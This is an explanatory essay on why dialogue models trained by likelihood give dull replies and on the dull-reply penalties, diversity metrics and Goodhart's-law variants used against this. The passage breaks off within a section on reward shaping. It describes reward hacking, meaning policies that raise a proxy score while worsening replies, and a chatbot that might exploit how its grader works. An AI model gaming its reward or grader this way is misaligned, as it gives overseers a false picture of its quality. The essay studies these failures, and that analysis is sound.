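# Goodhart's law in chatbot training: what happens when dull replies are penalised

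## Why chatbots trained on conversation give dull replies

Around 2015, several research groups began to build chatbots by training neural networks on huge collections of recorded dialogue. The networks produced fluent English with little content, and answered nearly everything with "I don't know". Researchers call a reply generic, or dull, if it would fit almost any message and so contains little that is specific to the one it answers.

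One remedy was the dull-reply penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the score of generic replies or of turns likely to draw them. The penalty is a computable stand-in for whether a conversation was any good, which a computer can't work out. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. A chatbot that avoids dull phrases by rambling, dodging or making things up would be a clear example.

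### Learning to predict the next turn

The basic method came from machine translation. A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network with two parts. An encoder reads the input one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and condenses it into a list of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to write the output, also one token at a time. When trained on English sentences paired with French ones, the model learns to translate. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained it on conversation instead, using each turn as the input and the next as the output. They trained one model on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each line as the reply to the line before.

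At every position the decoder gives each token in its vocabulary a probability. Multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply T and the product is the probability of that reply given the message S:

p(T | S) = p(t₁ | S) × p(t₂ | S, t₁) × p(t₃ | S, t₁, t₂) × …

Maximum-likelihood training takes a recorded pair, computes log p(T | S) for the reply that somebody actually gave, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise that figure. It repeats this over millions of pairs without measuring whether the replies were informative or true. Vinyals and Le pointed out that people talk to exchange information, usually with a longer-term goal, and that predicting the next line captures neither. They acknowledged in their abstract that their model was "optimizing the wrong objective function". The model could still manage simple exchanges, but when a person asked what it liked to talk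 about, it answered "nothing".

A trained chatbot assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method uses them to choose a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends a fixed number of promising partial replies in parallel, which usually gets closer to the most probable reply overall. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

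### "I don't know" beats "My name is Robert"

The best-known demonstration of the problem is a table in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* by Li, Galley and colleagues (2015). They trained a model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines, asked it three easy questions, and ran beam search with 200 candidates. The table shows the top-scoring replies next to more sensible ones that they picked by hand from further down the list. Each score is the reply's average log probability per word, so a score closer to zero means a more probable reply.

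| Message | Top reply | Score | A specific reply from lower down | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | −0.86 | I'm going home. | −1.09 |
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, −0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.40 per word and −1.55 to 0.21. The runners-up for the name question were no better. "I don't know!", "I don't know, sir." and "Oh, my god!" all ranked above any name the researchers listed.

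Film characters rarely say "I don't know". The phrase appears in only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data, about one in 220, so it is odd that it ranked first three times in a row.

Suppose a thousand characters are asked "What is your name?" Ten say "I don't know". The other 990 give their names, and no single reply among them appears more than six times. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives "I don't know" a probability of 1% and the most common of the other replies 0.6%. If asked for the single most probable reply, it will return "I don't know" every time, although 99% of the characters it learned from answered the question. Li and colleagues point out that 0.45% is a very large share for a single sentence, because the rest of the data is so varied. Jiwei Li's later thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that dull replies are much alike, while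 interesting ones differ from each other.

The amplification extended well beyond three questions. In the subtitle experiments, four stock strings, two of them starting with "I don't know", made up 32% of the baseline model's output. A version trained on Twitter conversations handled simple small talk well, answering "How are you doing?" with something like "I'm good, thanks, you?", but it replied to more complex messages with the stock phrases.

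Averaging over words favours phrases whose endings are easy to guess, as "know" is after "I don't". "Twenty-five" doesn't have this advantage. The gap in the last row of the table therefore partly reflects the scoring method, and the 32% figure is stronger evidence.

### How much of the blame belongs to the objective

Translation models train on the same objective but have this problem less, if at all. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, illustrate the difference with the sentence "I would add Metropolis to the list." Its two French translations are nearly identical, but replies to it might praise the film, discuss the director, or ask whether it came from a book. Wu and colleagues split the task into choosing a reply's words and putting them in order, and derive an upper limit on the first part that falls as the number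 of acceptable replies grows. Under that limit, the best strategy is to favour words that many replies share. Ordering the words then becomes largely a matter of ordinary fluency, with little reference to the message. The derivation relies on some strong simplifications, such as assuming that every reply has the same length, so it works better as an explanation than as a proof.

In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) deliberately shuffled the German sentences in the training data of an English-to-German translation system, so that English sentences were paired with unrelated German ones. With clean data, the system's output was 98.9% as long as the human translations. This fell to 92.6% with three quarters of the data shuffled and 74.0% with all of it shuffled, and the system also used more common words. For comparison, their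 dialogue model wrote replies 81.3% as long as the human ones. Shuffling all the data removes every link between input and output, which is much more extreme than ordinary conversation. Wei and colleagues claim only that having many plausible replies could be one cause of dullness, which seems right.

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, measure this openness by computing the entropy of the replies that follow each message in the data. Entropy is zero when the same reply always follows, and it grows as the replies become more numerous and more evenly distributed. It is high for "What did you do today?" and low for "What color is the sky?" They also compute the entropy of the messages that precede each reply, which is high for "I don't know" because it follows so many different messages. Some of the variation in replies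 is only a difference in wording. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even where they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can lose out to a worse one that has fewer synonyms.

For these reasons, the most probable reply can be a poor choice even if the model has learned the right probabilities. *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2015) reports that most of the top-probability replies from a model trained on film scripts were generic. Replies sampled at random from the same model didn't have this problem. They contained many topic-specific words and often kept to the subject. Machine translation has a similar problem. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) recounts a 2019 finding that an exact search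 for the most probable translation often returned no text at all.

Li and colleagues considered sampling as a way to make replies more varied, but thought it a patch. They wanted to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly, rather than "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". Csaky and colleagues worry that chatbots which rely on sampling for variety are more likely to produce ungrammatical or irrelevant replies.

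Some of these early models may simply have been badly tuned. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, checked how often a model scored "I don't know" above the recorded reply on examples from its own training data. It did so 71.5% of the time with default settings, but under 5% of the time after a thorough search over settings such as vocabulary size and label smoothing (which discourages the network from putting nearly all its probability on one token), with the same likelihood objective. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, had suspected a similar problem, arguing that over-confidence compounds from one token to the next, and had proposed label smoothing to reduce it.

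That result seriously weakens the claim that likelihood training makes dullness inevitable. However, although "I don't know" was no longer the top reply, the replies that replaced it were barely more interesting. Human raters scored the default model's replies 2.6 out of 5 for interest and the tuned model's 2.7, compared with 4.0 for replies written by people. Coherence rose from 3.5 to 3.8.

Some of the dullness also comes from the data, because people often say bland things and a chatbot that imitates them accurately would too. In *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, Han, Kim and Chang (2022) sorted the replies in a standard collection of everyday dialogues into 20 clusters by meaning, and almost half fell into the five largest. Those clusters tended to contain the blander replies, such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome".

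### Training on a reward instead

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply, not the recorded reply that likelihood training needs to copy. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) calls the conversation so far the state, a reply an action, and the score the reward. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability in each conversation. A sequence-to-sequence model is already a policy in this sense, and designers often start with one and train it further with reinforcement learning.

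Training aims to raise the expected reward, which for a single turn is the sum, over all possible replies, of each reply's probability times its reward. There are too many possible replies to list, so the common method, policy gradient, uses samples. The model samples a reply, and the designers' program computes its reward r and subtracts a baseline b, often the average of earlier rewards. The update then moves the model's weights in the direction that raises the log probability of that reply, by an amount proportional to r − b. Suppose a reply that gives a name scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and the average so far is 0.3. If the model samples "My name is Robert", the difference is +0.7 and the update makes that reply more probable. If it samples "I don't know", the difference is −0.3 and the update makes that reply less probable. Over many rounds, high-scoring replies come to dominate.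 Because the update depends only on the score, it gives the same weight to a reply that scored 1 through a quirk of the scoring as to one that deserved it.

Designers want good conversation, which no program can measure directly, so they use a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of the number of turns per session. Designers try to maximise it for social chatbots, as a sign that people are enjoying themselves, and to minimise it for booking assistants, as a sign that the job got done quickly. But a social chatbot that keeps misunderstanding people will also have more turns, because they have to repeat themselves. Any such difference between the proxy reward and what its designers want is called reward misspecification.

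Likelihood fits the same description, though few people would call it a reward. It is a computable proxy for good conversation, and the 2015 table shows the dull replies that result when a chatbot chooses by likelihood.

### Today's chatbots, and the question about penalties

No leading chatbot today is trained only on film subtitles. Developers start with a large language model pretrained on a very large amount of text, still by predicting the next token, and then train it further to behave as an assistant. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same message, a second network learns to predict which one they will choose, and its prediction serves as the reward. In 2018, Gao and colleagues identified such comparisons as promising because they are cheaper to collect than absolute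 scores and can be more reliable. Other rewards come from a model that grades the reply against written criteria, or from a program that checks the answer, for example by verifying a sum or running tests on code. Chatbots also now commonly sample their replies instead of searching for the single most probable one.

Current chatbots will tell you their name, so the failure in the 2015 table no longer occurs. But the rewards used in training are still largely proxies. When human raters mark down bland answers, or a written criterion favours engaging ones, training penalises dull replies, even if nobody describes it that way.

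The 2015 table gives some reason to hope that penalising dull replies improves conversation, because the good replies were already in the list and only needed to move up. But a penalty on stock phrases specifies only what a reply should avoid, not what should replace it, so the result may be a different failure. When Li and colleagues put their three questions to a model with a penalty, the replies to "What is your name?" included Peter, Tyler and Daniel, but the top-ranked reply was "Blue!"

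## What a dull-reply penalty measures

Designers of dull-reply penalties have used several computable proxies for dullness: how common the reply is, what sort of answer it is likely to get, how closely it resembles a list of stock phrases, and how rare its words are. These proxies give different results more often than one might expect. The best-known one, which scores the likely answer, doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's own reply was dull.

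### How common the reply is

The model that gave its name as "Blue!" chose replies by a score that favours fitting the message and penalises being common in general. If S is the message and T the reply, Li and colleagues in 2015 looked for the T with the highest value of

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

The first term is the usual likelihood. In the second term, p(T) is the probability that a language model gives the reply without seeing any message, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is 0, the score is plain likelihood. When λ is 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio p(T | S) / p(T), and this ratio is how many times more probable the reply becomes when the model sees the message.

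Suppose again that film characters answer "What is your name?" with "I don't know" 1% of the time and with "My name is Robert", which gives the most common name, 0.6% of the time. Suppose also that "I don't know" makes up 0.45% of all film lines and "My name is Robert" makes up 0.001%.

| λ | Score of "I don't know" | Score of "My name is Robert" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.61 | −5.12 |
| 0.5 | −1.90 | 0.64 |
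| 1 | 0.80 | 6.40 |

Without a penalty, "I don't know" scores higher than "My name is Robert", but a λ of about 0.08 is enough to make their scores equal. The question makes "I don't know" only 2.2 times more probable than usual, and "My name is Robert" 600 times more probable. By this definition, a reply is dull if people would say it about as often whatever the message.

By Bayes' theorem, the formula ranks replies in the same order as (1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T). The new term, p(S | T), is the probability of guessing the message from the reply. "My name is Robert" makes the question easy to guess, while "I don't know" could follow almost anything. Gao and colleagues say λ sets the trade-off between a reply's appropriateness and its lack of blandness.

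The 2015 work used this score only to choose replies. The researchers still trained the model by likelihood, partly so that they could change λ without retraining. In one version, the model generated a long list of candidates by likelihood, and the researchers then used the score to reorder them. As Gao and colleagues point out, such lists tend to be bland throughout, so reordering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

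### What sort of answer the turn draws

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot on a reward with three terms. They called the dull-reply penalty among them "ease of answering". They wrote a list of eight dull phrases, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about", and defined

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/N_s) log p(s | a)

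Here a is the turn the chatbot has just produced, the sum runs over the eight dull phrases s, and N_s is the number of tokens in s. To compute the reward, a program passes a to an ordinary likelihood-trained model as if it were a message, and calculates the log probability of each dull phrase as the model's next reply. It divides each log probability by the number of tokens in the phrase, averages the results over the eight phrases, and flips the sign, so the reward is higher when the dull phrases are less likely.

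This term penalises turns that somebody is likely to answer with "I don't know", whether or not the turns contain that phrase. "I don't know much about jazz. Who should I start with?" contains the phrase but might score well, because it gives the other speaker something to say. "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" would score badly if people tended to answer "I have no idea", even though the question is specific.

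The term was meant to keep a conversation going. Linguists have long noted that each turn constrains the next, and in their 2016 paper, the researchers object to "I don't know" because "it closes the conversation down". They used a similar measure to choose their opening lines, keeping the 0.8 million of 10 million subtitle messages that were least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about".

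The formula scores the reply that the chatbot's utterance draws, not the utterance itself. The 2016 paper blurs this distinction just below the formula, where it defends the short list by arguing that a system less likely to generate the listed phrases is also less likely to generate other dull ones. That argument is about what the chatbot says. *Improving a sequence-to-sequence nlp model using a reinforcement learning policy algorithm* (2022), which reuses the reward, renames the term "simplicity of response" and explains it as "the avoidance of utterances with dull responses", which could mean avoiding either giving dull replies or drawing them.

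In practice, dull turns and turns that draw dull answers overlap somewhat, because a dull turn often draws a dull answer. During training, the chatbot talked to another simulated agent. In one sample conversation from an earlier model, the two agents exchange the same two complaints about not making sense until the transcript ends. A penalty on drawing dull answers should discourage the turns that start such a loop.

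Another complication is that p(s | a) comes from the kind of model that falls back on stock phrases when a message gets complicated. A thoughtful, complicated turn may therefore lose reward because the scoring model assigns a high probability to dull replies, even if a human would have had plenty to say.

### The full 2016 reward

The complete reward for a turn is

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

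The second term, r₂, stands for new information. The encoder converts each of the chatbot's last two turns into a list of numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the term is −log cos(h₁, h₂). When the two lists point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the reward is 0. When the turns differ, the cosine is smaller and the reward is larger. A cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.3. This term is needed because ease of answering alone might do little to stop two agents from repeating "See you later" to each other, as they do in another of the paper's samples, since the obvious answer to that line isn't on the list of dull replies.

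The third term, r₃, stands for coherence:

r₃ = (1/N_a) log p(a | the previous two turns) + (1/N_q) log p(q | a)

Here q is the turn the chatbot is answering, and N_a and N_q are the lengths of a and q. Li and colleagues added this term to avoid replies that are "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent". They evidently expected that a model could raise the other two terms with bad text, and they gave coherence as much weight as those two terms combined.

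Apart from the averaging over words, r₃ has the same form as the 2015 score with λ set to one half. So the 2016 reward does discourage the chatbot from saying "I don't know", but through p(q | a) in the coherence term. The other half of r₃ is ordinary likelihood, which pulls the chatbot back towards the safe replies it started with.

To see how the weights trade off, suppose a chatbot changes its turn so that r₁ rises from 1.1 to 2.2. This roughly corresponds to the scoring model lowering the probability of each word in a dull answer from one third to one ninth. Since r₁ has a weight of 0.25, the total rises by 1.1 × 0.25 = 0.275. Coherence, r₃, has a weight of 0.5, so it can fall by up to 0.55 before the total drops below its starting value, assuming that r₂ stays the same.

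A loss of 0.55 is larger than it looks because it is measured in logarithms per word. If the whole loss falls on the likelihood half of r₃, the typical probability of each word can shrink to 58% of what it was, for example from 0.40 to 0.23, without lowering the chatbot's total reward. A five-word reply would then be about sixteen times less probable.

The first term also has no upper limit. When the probability per word of the dull answers falls to one in a thousand, r₁ reaches 6.9, and at one in a million it reaches 13.8. Coherence is a sum of log probabilities, so it can never rise above zero. It can fall a long way, but a large enough gain in r₁ will offset any particular loss. The weights determine how large that gain must be, but they don't set a minimum for coherence.

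### How closely the reply resembles a list

Later work applied the list to the chatbot's own words. Cho, Takahashi and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation*, again wrote a list of dull phrases by hand. A separate network turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that similar sentences get similar numbers. If D is the list and e(T) is the embedding of the reply, the penalised quantity is

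(1/|D|) Σ cos(e(T), e(d)), summed over the phrases d in D

By this definition, a dull reply is one that sounds like the phrases on the list. The formula doesn't include the message S, so "I don't know" gets the same penalty after every message. The method depends on dull phrases lying close together, so that a short list covers many paraphrases, an assumption also made in 2016. Scores fall in a fairly narrow range, with a model trained by likelihood averaging 0.71 on test dialogues before reward training and 0.60 after. Cho and colleagues added rewards for surprise, for asking questions and for length. The length reward ran from −0.2 for replies under five tokens to 0.5 for replies of fifteen or more.

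Current versions often replace the fixed list with another measure of dullness. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that compares a character's reply with that character's earlier replies. It breaks sentences into pairs of adjacent written characters, divides the number of pairs that two sentences share by the number found in either, and penalises the closest match. This reward treats dullness as repeating oneself, much as the new-information term of 2016 did.

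*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) defines penalties by describing the replies to penalise. One penalty, for a model trained on counselling conversations, covers replies that end with a formulaic question such as "Anything else I can support you with?" A description can cover wordings that nobody thought to list. This penalty conflicts with rewarding ease of answering, which would probably favour that question because "No, thanks" is an easy answer.

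### How rare the words are

The remaining approach ignores whole replies and counts words. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *An Attentional Neural Conversation Model with Improved Specificity*, built a chatbot from help-desk conversations about Windows and Office, and measured specificity by inverse document frequency (IDF), a standard tool of search engines:

idf(w) = log(N / n_w)

N is the number of sentences in the data, and n_w is the number that contain the word w. A reply's score is the average over its words. Suppose the data has a million sentences, "I" appears in 300,000 of them, and "don't" and "know" appear in 50,000 each. "I don't know" then scores 2.4. If "my" appears in 100,000 sentences, "name" in 10,000, "is" in 200,000 and "Robert" in 1,000, then "My name is Robert" scores 3.9. "Robert" alone scores 6.9, because the average no longer includes the more common words. "Marmalade",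 if it appears in ten sentences, scores 11.5 as a reply to any question.

Yao and colleagues used this average as a training reward in an unusually cautious way. They calculated the reward from the model's own reply, as is usual in policy gradient, but the update changed the probability of the reply the human agent had given. They set the baseline at 1.0, while the model's replies averaged about 2.4, so most updates pushed the model towards something a person had said, which gave it little chance to discover "Marmalade".

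See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, rescaled the measure to run from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest:

NIDF(w) = (IDF(w) − min IDF) / (max IDF − min IDF)

They used the average over a reply to measure its specificity, and steered a chatbot's choice of words with that measure. Raters found moderately steered chatbots more interesting, so the measure tracks something people care about. But it doesn't take into account the message being answered or the order of the words in the reply.

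### Distinct-n, the usual test of success

Researchers need a way to check whether a penalty has worked, and most have used distinct-n, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2015. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n pools all the replies that a system gives on a test set and divides the number of different n-grams by the total number:

distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

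If a chatbot answers three messages with "I don't know", it has used three different words out of nine and two different word pairs out of six, so distinct-1 and distinct-2 are both 0.33. *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2018) counts whole sentences in the same way. In its subtitle data, 84% of the replies were distinct, compared with 26% of the replies from a standard model trained on that data.

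Distinct-n detects a chatbot that keeps repeating itself, but not one that is dull in many different ways. The four replies "I don't know", "Haven't a clue", "No idea, sorry" and "Search me" contain eleven words, all different, so they get a perfect score. The 2015 researchers met this problem when they added an older technique for increasing variety. The wording became more varied but the meaning didn't, and the replies were no better than before.

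Their own results also show that people do not always prefer the system with the higher distinct-2 score. On Twitter conversations, a system built on an older style of machine translation scored 0.35, against 0.27 for their best model. Human judges asked to favour replies specific to the message still preferred their best model.

Reply length also distorts the score. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words so as not to favour long replies, but this penalises them instead, because the total grows faster than the number of different words as a text gets longer. A chatbot can therefore raise its distinct-n by giving shorter replies. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, note that psychologists met the same effect decades ago when they measured the vocabulary of children with communication disorders.

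Their corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct, divides the number of different words by

V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C the total number of words. This is how many different words one would expect from drawing C words at random from the vocabulary, all equally likely. With a vocabulary of 30,000, it comes to about 980 for a thousand words and about 29,000 for a hundred thousand. Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the variety of replies from ten dialogue systems. On everyday dialogues the old score had a correlation of 0.67 with the ratings and the new one 0.70, and on subtitles the figures were 0.56 and 0.60. That is a modest gain on ten systems, and the workers were rating variety, which isn't the same as quality.

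Researchers still use both scores. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) reports both for sixteen solutions to each of its mathematics problems, and *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) applies the original formula to text from diffusion models.

Distinct-n began as a test, but its formula has also been used as a reward. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) scores each answer by the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It adds a term that rises with length up to fifty words, a bonus of 0.3 for containing a sentence-ending punctuation mark, and a penalty for answers under five words. None of these terms depends on the question, and a list of fifty different words in alphabetical order, with a full stop at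 the end, would get the maximum on every term.

### Four hard cases

The table gives the scores expected from the formulas for four short exchanges. Only the first three replies are sensible.

| Message | Reply | Commonness | Ease of answering | Similarity to a list | Word rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain on my wedding day next June? | I don't know. | Good | Uncertain | Very poor | Poor |
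| My grandfather died last month. | I'm so sorry. | Good | Fairly good | Depends on the list | Poor |
| Hello! | Hello! | Good | Good | Depends on the list | Middling |
| What is your name? | Marmalade. | Depends on λ | Poor | Good | Excellent |

Commonness does best on the sensible replies because it is the only one of the four that compares the reply with the message. If 30% of people answer the wedding question with "I don't know", the phrase is 67 times more probable there than in general, so the formula treats it as a specific reply. But this works only where people usually don't know, and the formula has no information about what the chatbot knows. Similarity to a list penalises "I don't know" equally whether it is honest or lazy.

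Li and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an occasional "I don't know" might go unnoticed in a natural conversation, and that the problem is a chatbot that always says it. Their complaint was about a pattern over many replies, but a penalty calculated separately for each reply is the same for the tenth "I don't know" as for the first.

The condolence comes from See and colleagues, who suggest "I'm so sorry. Were you close to your grandfather?" as a suitable reply. Their unsteered chatbot often produced unrelated questions such as "Do you have any pets?" That question might well score better than the condolence on two of the four penalties, because it is very easy to answer and "pets" is a rarer word than "sorry". A formulaic reply can also be appropriate when somebody is grieving. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that people like language models' sympathetic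 replies even though they follow a small number of templates, often starting with a paraphrase of what the person wrote and a line validating their feelings.

"Hello!" is a common reply in general but far more common after another greeting, so a penalty on commonness that takes the preceding message into account does not penalise it there. A distinct-n score would still fall if the chatbot said "Hello!" to everyone who said hello, even though that is the right reply.

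"Marmalade" shows the opposite pattern. Ease of answering should penalise it, since a baffled listener may well say "I don't know what you are talking about". Similarity to a list doesn't penalise it, and word rarity scores it above any real name. Under the commonness score, the outcome depends on λ and on how well the model estimates tiny probabilities. Suppose the word makes up one reply in 100 million overall, but the model wrongly estimates it at one in 10 million after this question. It then scores below "I don't know" when λ is 0.5 (−6.9) and above it when λ is 1 (2.3).

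## How Goodhart's law applies to a conversational reward

In human conversation, rare words are a fairly good sign of an interesting reply. They become a worse sign when designers reward a chatbot for using them, because "Marmalade" then scores higher than any real name, even when the reply should be a name. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, described this kind of breakdown in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 summary of a chapter by Keith Hoskin.

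Under either wording, the measure becomes less informative, but the goal doesn't necessarily suffer. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish three cases by what happens to the goal as the score keeps rising. In the benign case, the score no longer helps to tell good replies from better ones near the top of its range, but quality still rises. In the weak case, quality stays below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum. A dull-reply penalty could therefore be subject to Goodhart's law and still improve the chatbot.

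### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. High-scoring replies tend to be good, but error also tends to have raised their scores. Suppose a score is the sum of a reply's real interest and an independent random error, both normally distributed, and that interest has twice the variance of the error. A reply that scores 6 points above average is, on average, 4 points more interesting than average, and the other 2 points come from error. Reordering 200 candidates by how common they are has this problem, because a language model can only estimate how common each one is. The top-ranked reply will often be one whose frequency the model has underestimated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball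 players on height alone, and treats this variant as the easiest to deal with, since one can discount high scores in advance. If the errors are all of similar size, the top-scoring reply is still the most likely to be the best.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that give wrong readings above the speeds they were designed for. In the earlier word-rarity example, ordinary sentences scored between 2 and 4 and "Marmalade" scored 11.5. Within the ordinary range, a higher score may well mean a more specific reply. People don't hold conversations that score 11.5, so the data contain no evidence of what one would be like. The 2016 reward for ease of answering has a similar weakness. It depends on a model trained on human dialogue, and that model's estimates of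 the likely answer are little better than guesses when the chatbot writes something no human would.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated because of something the optimiser bypasses. People who know a lot about watches use words like "escapement" and have interesting things to say about watches, and their knowledge causes both. Reward training can put "escapement" into a chatbot's replies without adding any knowledge, and the replies are then no more interesting than before. This can happen even when their rarity scores aren't extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant call the most direct version metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes students' grades.

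Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different aims. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An early chatbot doesn't fit this description well, because policy gradient just makes high-scoring replies more probable. People fit it better. If reviewers judge dialogue systems by distinct-2, for example, a research team has a reason to favour short replies, which raise the score. A chatbot that could work out how its grader operates might also fit.

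### When a proxy can be hacked

Reward hacking means optimising an imperfect proxy reward and getting poor results by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_true(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

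J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ would then look like an improvement but make the conversation worse. This can happen even when the proxy ranks individual replies correctly. Suppose someone asks a chatbot its name, and the chatbot has three possible replies.

| Reply | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| My name is Robert. | 10 | 10 |
| People call me all sorts of things. | 2 | 7 |
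| I don't know. | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the replies in the same order, so a designer comparing replies one by one would find no fault. But a policy assigns a probability to each reply, and its average reward depends on those probabilities. A chatbot that gives its name half the time and says "I don't know" the other half averages 5 on both rewards. One that always answers "People call me all sorts of things" averages 7 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Training that moves the chatbot from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward while making its replies worse.

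Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy has this defect. If policies can use any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The problem remains even among policies with a nearly perfect proxy score. With a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and isn't constant. Real networks fall between these cases because they have far fewer weights than there are possible conversations, so they can't produce every combination of probabilities. The theory only partly covers such restricted sets.

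One of the paper's examples is a robot that should clean three rooms but is rewarded for cleaning only some of them. In that example, leaving things out of the reward is harmless as long as they matter less in total than any single thing the reward includes. The 2016 reward covered ease of answering, new information and coherence, but not whether the reply was true. By the same rule, leaving out truth would be harmless only if truth mattered less than ease of answering.

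A dull-reply penalty is therefore almost certainly hackable in principle. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and call their definition arguably too strict because it compares any two policies, including ones that training would never reach. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy reward would undervalue doing so.

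Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a dull-reply penalty, the natural reference policy is the chatbot before reward training. The proxy is then hackable if a chatbot that fully maximises it converses worse than the dull one it started as. Experiments can address this question.

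### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning, has a history of unintended results. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote a 1998 report on a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

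Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't cause this. Let s be the state before an action and s′ the state after it, which in a chatbot would be the conversation before and after a turn. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. The bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding F to the reward does not change which policies are best.

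The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. The bonuses for successive turns are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. In their sum, every potential cancels except those of the first and last states. If all finished conversations have a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the chatbot said in between. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, each step forward earns 3 and each step back loses 3, so riding in a circle earns nothing.

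The 2016 ease-of-answering reward does not cancel out in this way, because it is practically always positive and the chatbot receives it again at every turn. Suppose the true reward is 1 for telling someone your name, minus 0.1 for each turn taken. Suppose also that every turn earns 2 for ease of answering, which adds 0.5 at a weight of 0.25. For comparison, the table includes a potential-based bonus, where Φ is 0.5 while the latest turn is easy to answer and 0 before the first turn and after the last.

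| What the chatbot does | True reward | Total with a bonus every turn | Total with a potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its name at once | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Asks four easy questions, then gives its name | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

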